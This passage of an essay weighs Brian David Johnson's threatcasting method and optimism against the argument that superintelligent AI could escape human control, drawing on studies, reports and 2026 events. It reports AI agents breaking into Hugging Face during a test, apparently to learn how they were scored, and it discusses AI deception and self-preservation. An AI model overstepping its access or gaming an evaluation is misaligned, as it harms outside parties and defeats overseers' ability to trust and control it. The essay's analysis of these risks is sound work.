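Their 2020 chapter adds that the Army Cyber Institute turned *The New Dogs of War* and the earlier report into graphic novellas to teach soldiers about cyberattacks. So people use the results, and some have paid for projects based on them. That is more than most reports achieve, but it doesn't show that the method has stopped an attack. The chapter concedes that the method's results "cannot be mathematically validated" at present.

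The most revealing criticism comes from Brown (2021), an analyst at the lab whose doctoral committee included Johnson. His dissertation, *Thinking Like a Futurist*, studies how to do threatcasting well, "assuming it works as advertised". Brown found that participants get so absorbed in inventing the disaster that they neglect the solutions, and he suggests holding a separate event just for backcasting. At one such session, on information warfare, several participants recommended things that fitted existing military doctrine. This is awkward for Johnson's rule, because his workshop is designed to make people responsible for their dystopias, yet they still focus more on the disaster than on the solutions.

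An independent evaluation would help, but the wider field has few. *Strategic foresight for competitive advantage* (2024) notes that people often choose foresight techniques out of habit or personal preference, and that the field still lacks systematic evaluation. Threatcasting would be fairly easy to test. A large company could have some of its security teams do it and others hold an ordinary planning meeting of the same length, then count the safeguards each team had put in place a year later. This would show whether the story leads teams to add more safeguards than ordinary planning does, though not whether those safeguards prevented any attacks.

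Stories of this kind also face a political objection. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, has criticised the French military's "Red Team", which recruits science-fiction writers to imagine future wars. It argues that when such stories present the armed forces as the only institution able to handle a crisis, they make the public more willing to accept military influence. This criticism applies only partly to *The New Dogs of War*, which assigns plenty of work to universities and charities. But soldiers and security officials made up much of the group, and that probably affected which dangers seemed worth a story.

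Johnson and Vanatta admit that people can't threatcast what they can't imagine, and they doubt that a workshop in 1935 would have foreseen the atomic bomb. The example is strange because H. G. Wells wrote a novel about atomic weapons in 1914, as *The New Dogs of War* points out. The physicist Leo Szilard had read it, and later said that this was why he tried to keep his 1934 patent on the nuclear chain reaction secret. The novel had led Szilard to take a sensible precaution, but too few people would act, and the bomb was built anyway. Johnson and Vanatta say that threatcasting works only if the participants go on to act.

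### Do frightening stories get people to act?

Research on frightening messages supports Johnson's demand for a remedy better than it supports his warnings about fear. Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined results from 248 samples with more than 27,000 people, mostly from studies of health messages. The frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 of a standard deviation on average, a modest effect. They worked better when they included assurance that people could take the recommended action. Messages without that assurance still had some effect, and the researchers found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired.

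Other psychologists think this overstates how well fear works. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening Communication*, looked only at experiments that varied both the threat and people's confidence that they could deal with it. In the very few they found, threats changed behaviour only when people felt able to act, which is close to what Johnson says.

These studies are mostly about actions one person can take, such as getting vaccinated. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear worked better for one-off actions than for repeated ones. A bank can set up a reporting line for people like Harriet once, but watching for warning signs over ten years is much harder to sustain.

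A large experiment on climate change shows that fear can make people spread a message without making them do more about the problem. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science*, tested 11 short interventions on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. Gloomy information increased online sharing of climate messages the most. But none of the interventions got people to put more effort into a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several made them do less. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation increased policy support the most, though by less than three percentage points. Like Johnson's exercise, the letter makes people think about a particular person living in the future.

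Fiction can also influence which actions people think are acceptable. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments with dystopian stories such as *The Hunger Games*, in which teenagers rebel against a cruel government. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but didn't reduce their trust in politics. So readers may learn a remedy from a dystopia even when its author hasn't thought about one. They could pick up a much better habit from most of the 2017 workshop's stories, in which somebody notices that a system is behaving strangely and investigates.

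## How does his view compare with the view that AI could cause a catastrophe?

Johnson does not seem to have said publicly whether he thinks AI could escape human control and kill everyone. In 2012 he appeared on Singularity 1 on 1, a podcast named after the point at which machines might surpass people, but the topics its host, Danaylov, listed afterwards were mostly about Intel and futurism. Any comparison between Johnson and people who fear such a catastrophe therefore has to be inferred from what he has said about other dangers.

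*The New Dogs of War*, the 2017 threatcasting report on AI weapons, is the closest he has come to the subject. He directed the lab and ran the workshop behind it, but the report has four authors and draws on all the participants' ideas, so not every line is necessarily his.

### What the workshop made of superintelligence

The participants heard six talks, including one by the writer Sam Harris on whether people can build AI without losing control of it. Harris assumed that intelligence is a matter of processing information, that people will keep improving their machines, and that humans are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence. If all three are true, he argued, people will eventually build machines much smarter than themselves. He didn't expect the machines to be malicious, but he thought they could destroy people in pursuit of their own goals, just as people wipe out ants they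 don't hate when they want to put up a building.

In their notes on the talk, participants suggested treaties to deal with an unregulated race, and simulations to find out when an AI might act against human interests. One group, exasperated by Harris, wrote "He offers no hope," then proposed controls and open sharing of technical knowledge. Another note included a recommendation to build in as much oversight as possible, followed by the question of how anyone could do that if Harris was right. The report's recommendations don't address that question.

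Johnson and colleagues called superintelligence "a very real possibility" and cited warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. They complained that hardly anyone was studying simpler AI weapons, such as software that finds an employee to blackmail. Extortion cases since then have shown that they were right to worry about those weapons. But neglecting a smaller danger doesn't make the larger one less likely. The workshop's second day also mostly excluded Harris's scenario, because every threat had to have a human villain.

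### The case for expecting a catastrophe

The catastrophic-risk view holds that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower much or all of humanity. Its best-known recent version is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build, which would threaten humanity's survival. Soares explained the reasoning in a podcast, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025).

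Soares starts with how companies make AI. Engineers write the program that trains a model, but they don't write the model's behaviour, which emerges from huge amounts of data and computing power. He says that AI is therefore "grown rather than crafted". When ChatGPT began flattering its users too much, nobody at OpenAI could find the line of code that caused this and delete it.

A model trained this way may not pursue what its makers wanted. Soares compares this to the human taste for sugar and fat, which led our ancestors to eat well when both were scarce but leads us to eat Oreos now that we can make them. An AI that is helpful in training may be pursuing something that only happens to coincide with being helpful. Once it is more capable, it will have more ways to get that thing, and any small gap between its goal and helpfulness could become large.

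Soares argues that good behaviour so far doesn't show that an AI cares about people, because an AI that did and one with odd drives would both look helpful during training. He looks at cases where the two would behave differently. For example, when asked what to tell a user who seems psychotic, a chatbot says the user should get some sleep, yet chatbots have encouraged such users' delusions.

Several companies say they are trying to build superintelligence. Soares says that if a system smarter than any person doesn't care about people and uses the world's resources for its own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Engineers normally improve a design by watching early versions fail, but nobody would survive this failure to build the next one.

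This argument is much better than the Skynet story Johnson jokes about, because it doesn't require the machine to be conscious or to hate anyone. Its weakest step is from an AI with slightly wrong aims to the death of everyone. Such a system would have to defeat all attempts to stop it, and unless progress is very sudden, people will see weaker systems fail first. Soares thinks those failures will teach too little about stronger systems, and he may be right. He says he can't predict how the end would come, but that someone can be sure Magnus Carlsen will beat a six-year-old at chess without knowing the moves. That is a fair answer, though it leaves outsiders with little to check.

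The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more cautious than Johnson. It says that people could lose control only if AI systems had the ability to undermine that control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave them the opportunity. Some experts think human extinction is plausible. Others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Johnson's emphasis on human choices fits the last condition well, because people decide what access and permissions an AI system gets. The report also warns that competition may push companies to spend less on safeguards.

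In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies such as deception, self-preservation and copying oneself to other computers. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence, not a probability. Several studies had found AI systems deceiving people, but mostly in artificial tests. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it is already dated. Uuk and colleagues also note that nobody could responsibly run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities. We may therefore not get strong proof before the danger is real, so the lack of it is not very reassuring.

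### Rejecting fatalism while expecting the worst

Many people who foresee extinction aren't the fatalists Johnson complains about, though they can sound like them. Soares tells listeners to "push back whenever someone says it's inevitable" and describes the race to superintelligence as a choice humanity can make differently. When the host asked whether he feared that AI would kill him and everyone he loves, he said, "I expect it to." He said he did much of his mourning in 2012, but he still campaigns. Despite his pessimism, he behaves much like Johnson, who calls himself an optimist by choice.

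Soares also passes Johnson's test, since he says what to do about his dystopia, which makes it more useful. He wants a global ban on developing superintelligence. Governments would enforce it by monitoring the specialised chips and enormous data centres that AI training needs, and citizens can help by telling their representatives that they are worried. The workshop's idea of a register for AI hardware would be a small step in the same direction. Soares would go much further, and his remedy can be frightening too, because he would have other countries sabotage a country's project if it refused to stop and diplomacy failed.

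Politicians have taken up the idea of a ban. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development in the United States. It has not become law. To propose a ban, its sponsors must think people can prevent superintelligent AI.

Two months later, Anthropic provided a strong example of Johnson's point that people set the timetable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how well an AI's aims match what people intend. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Soares had made a similar point about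 hunger strikes outside AI companies, saying that the race would go on even if one company shut down completely. A company can control its own schedule and still have very little control over the future, and Johnson's advice raises the same problem for individuals.

Some people who fear a catastrophe have expressed fatalism about it. Harris told his audience that the train had left the station and "there's no brake to pull", although he still wanted a huge research effort to make AI safe. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that Yudkowsky announced "death with dignity" as his institute's new strategy, because humanity wasn't going to solve the problem or even try very hard. Yudkowsky published the post on April Fool's Day 2022, so it is unclear how seriously he meant it. Three years later he co-authored a book intended to get policymakers to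 act.

### Is the main danger misuse or loss of control?

Johnson usually worries about misuse, in which people use AI as a weapon or tool. In The Creative Process' *Brian David Johnson*, he says that he asks people who talk to him about AI, "What are you optimizing for?" He has also hosted a discussion of this with other writers and technologists, Center for Science and the Imagination's *Dark Possibilities and Grim Realities*. The question is an excellent one for a company's directors, but it assumes that a machine will pursue what people want once they know what that is. Soares argues that developers can know exactly what they want and still get something else.

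This disagreement became less theoretical in July 2026, when AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, during a test of the agents' cybersecurity skills. No criminal or hostile state was behind the attack. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents had joined it and that their main aim seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring the test.

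The best defense of Johnson's view is that people built those agents, decided how to test them and chose the safeguards. He would say, as he does about jobs, that a company did this, not "AI". California appears to hold the company responsible too, since it sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

The reply is right about responsibility, since a company that could blame its software would have less reason to be careful. But the incident was still an accident rather than misuse, and the two call for different precautions. Police and spies can look for people with a motive to attack, while preventing an accident of this kind takes better training, stronger barriers and someone watching the agents. Knowing that OpenAI was responsible would not have let anyone predict what its agents would do.

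The break-in was also not a loss of control in the severe sense used by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Still, the report said in February that AI systems had shown only rudimentary forms of the relevant abilities, in laboratory settings, and that they usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Five months later, agents had broken into another company's real systems. The break-in is evidence that AI can do harm nobody ordered, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI could defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

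The two dangers also overlap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people could lose control of AI because somebody deliberately releases a highly autonomous system. Johnson's habit of asking who can use a technology, and on whom, would help in that case. His workshop could also cover accidents quite easily if a die roll sometimes gave a group no villain. The group would then have to explain how ordinary people doing their jobs had caused the disaster, and what could have stopped it.

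### Does anybody have to build it?

On this question, the 2017 report is hard to reconcile with Johnson's belief in an open future. Johnson and colleagues described a race to create the first "true" AI and warned that a rival who did so "even a week before us" would have a significant advantage. They asked what the United States should do if a country with different values won. The United States could keep the foreign technology out until it had its own, but American companies might fall behind. It could adopt the technology and patch it to suit American values, but they thought such patches never work well. They concluded, "The only solution left: we need to be first to the AI market."

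They did not consider an agreement that nobody should build it, although elsewhere they suggested exploring an international body to prevent AI weapons. In the terms of Johnson's joke about Des Moines, they treated the destination as fixed and asked only who would arrive first. The report's conclusion adds that nobody should let the media, storytellers "or even this report" delay advances in AI. That is a strange request from people who had just spent two days imagining how AI could go wrong, since such an exercise might find a good reason for delay.

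A reasonable defence of this position is that if other countries will build powerful AI whatever the United States does, it may be safer for a democracy to build it first. But every competitor can reason in the same way, and then the belief that nobody can stop the race helps to keep it going. The defence also assumes that the winner will control what it has built. Harris had told the workshop that the winner would gain the whole world, but only if it did not destroy that world straight afterwards. The report repeats his fear of losing the race but leaves out this condition.

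Soares rejects the assumption, saying that a country that creates a superintelligence won't necessarily have one that does what the country wants. If he is right, being first is no advantage, and the workshop's commitment to avoiding bad futures would favour an agreement to stop. If he is wrong, a ban could deprive people of enormous benefits. Johnson's principle that people build the future doesn't settle whether Soares is right, because it applies equally to building a laboratory and to signing a treaty that closes it.

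### Does sounding the alarm do harm?

The 2017 report also warned about alarm itself, mostly in connection with jobs. It said that frightening talk, spread by the media and by businesses that sell retraining, could have a "greater destabilizing effect on society than the actual job loss". It warned that the public could come to distrust AI and that the country could fall behind, and it recommended a balanced "counter-narrative" about AI's benefits. It offered no evidence that talk of job losses does more damage than the losses themselves. Such a result would be surprising, since losing a job affects people whether or not the media reports it.

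Extinction is a more alarming subject, but there is little sign that talking about it has destabilised anything. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (March 2026) reports that more than 30,000 people had signed a letter a few years earlier demanding a pause in AI development. Most people then moved on and used AI for things like planning their children's birthday parties. The warnings had returned by September, when a new round of predictions brought Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, dozens of press requests within a couple of days. In *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (2026), Véliz mentions someone who felt physically ill after reading the predictions. So alarm can hurt individuals, which is a good reason to raise it carefully.

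Véliz is probably the current critic of AI whose views are closest to Johnson's. She tells readers that the future is unwritten and asks what they are doing to build the one they want. She also holds that only human beings are moral agents, so people should ask how dangerous the companies that make and use AI are, rather than how dangerous AI is. In her book *Prophecy*, she argues that forecasts are rarely neutral and help to shape the future, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *New book by Dr Carissa Véliz explores the power of prediction*. Johnson made a similar point to Tech Arena in 2023, saying that people who make predictions are "generally trying to sell you something or scare you". Véliz thinks that a technology executive can do both at once, by frightening people into giving him more power to control what he is making.

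She is right that readers should ask who gains from a prediction, but a person with something to sell can still be telling the truth, so the answer only tells readers how carefully to check the prediction. The criticism also doesn't fit Soares well, since he wants to shut down the race these executives are running. He thinks many insiders understate their fears. He told Clearer Thinking that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, publicly puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 10% or more. According to Soares, Hinton has also said that his own estimate is nearer 50% and that he lowers it partly out of respect for colleagues.

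Véliz doesn't want to stop or slow AI in general, although she would stop technologies that surveil and predict people. She says slowing down makes sense only if what people are building is toxic. Soares believes superintelligence is toxic, so on this point they disagree more about the technology's dangers than about whether people have a choice.

According to america2.news' *The Power of Predictions with Carissa Véliz*, she also argues that loud warnings about killer robots distract from the danger of AI-enabled authoritarianism. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a broader version of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in total, they showed participants news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its present effects on society or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made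 people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Throughout the experiments, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence, at least for ordinary readers, against the idea that worrying about one danger makes people worry less about another. It doesn't show whether the same is true of politicians, who have limited time and money. It also doesn't test the 2017 report's warning about a destabilised society, because reading a few headlines is very different from hearing for years that everyone may die.

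### Can laws and norms catch up in time?

In his hammer comparison, Johnson relies on laws, culture and norms to stop people misusing a tool. Societies developed those rules over a very long time, and they could learn from injuries because no single hammer could hurt everyone. People also had time to make and correct mistakes with the cars and televisions he likes to discuss. If Soares is right that people get no second attempt with superintelligence, their experience with these earlier technologies is a poor guide to it.

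Nuclear weapons are a harder case, and both sides cite them. Soares cites efforts to limit their spread as proof that people can hold back from a dangerous technology. Johnson and colleagues point out that it took decades and international treaties to work out how to monitor nuclear programmes, even though these need materials that are hard to obtain. Those efforts also came after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities. The example shows that restraint is possible, but not that governments can manage it before the first disaster or quickly enough for AI.

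Johnson's method partly addresses this problem, because threatcasting is meant to let people learn from a disaster that hasn't happened. He told Tech Arena that he had written "some very negative things about the future of AI" so that people could avoid those futures. That is the right approach to a danger that people may get only one chance to avoid. But workshop participants also consider how people could recover from each threat, and nobody can plan a recovery from extinction. For that threat, all the work would have to go into prevention, which could include not building the system.

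Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think there is probably more time than Soares expects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. But they argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change, and they usually change slowly. The researchers want to reform institutions, and they call society's ability to withstand and recover from shocks the most neglected defence against AI risks. Prospect magazine contrasted an earlier paper by Kapoor and Narayanan, "AI as Normal Technology", with the views of AI "prophets" such as the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

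This view should appeal to Johnson. It keeps people at the centre, expects AI to spread through ordinary organisations, and gives his workshops a useful role. It also corrects a weakness in his advice, because a hospital or a power company can prepare for an AI failure in ways that a patient or a customer can't. But slow adoption protects people only from dangers that depend on adoption. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face without needing it to adopt them first.
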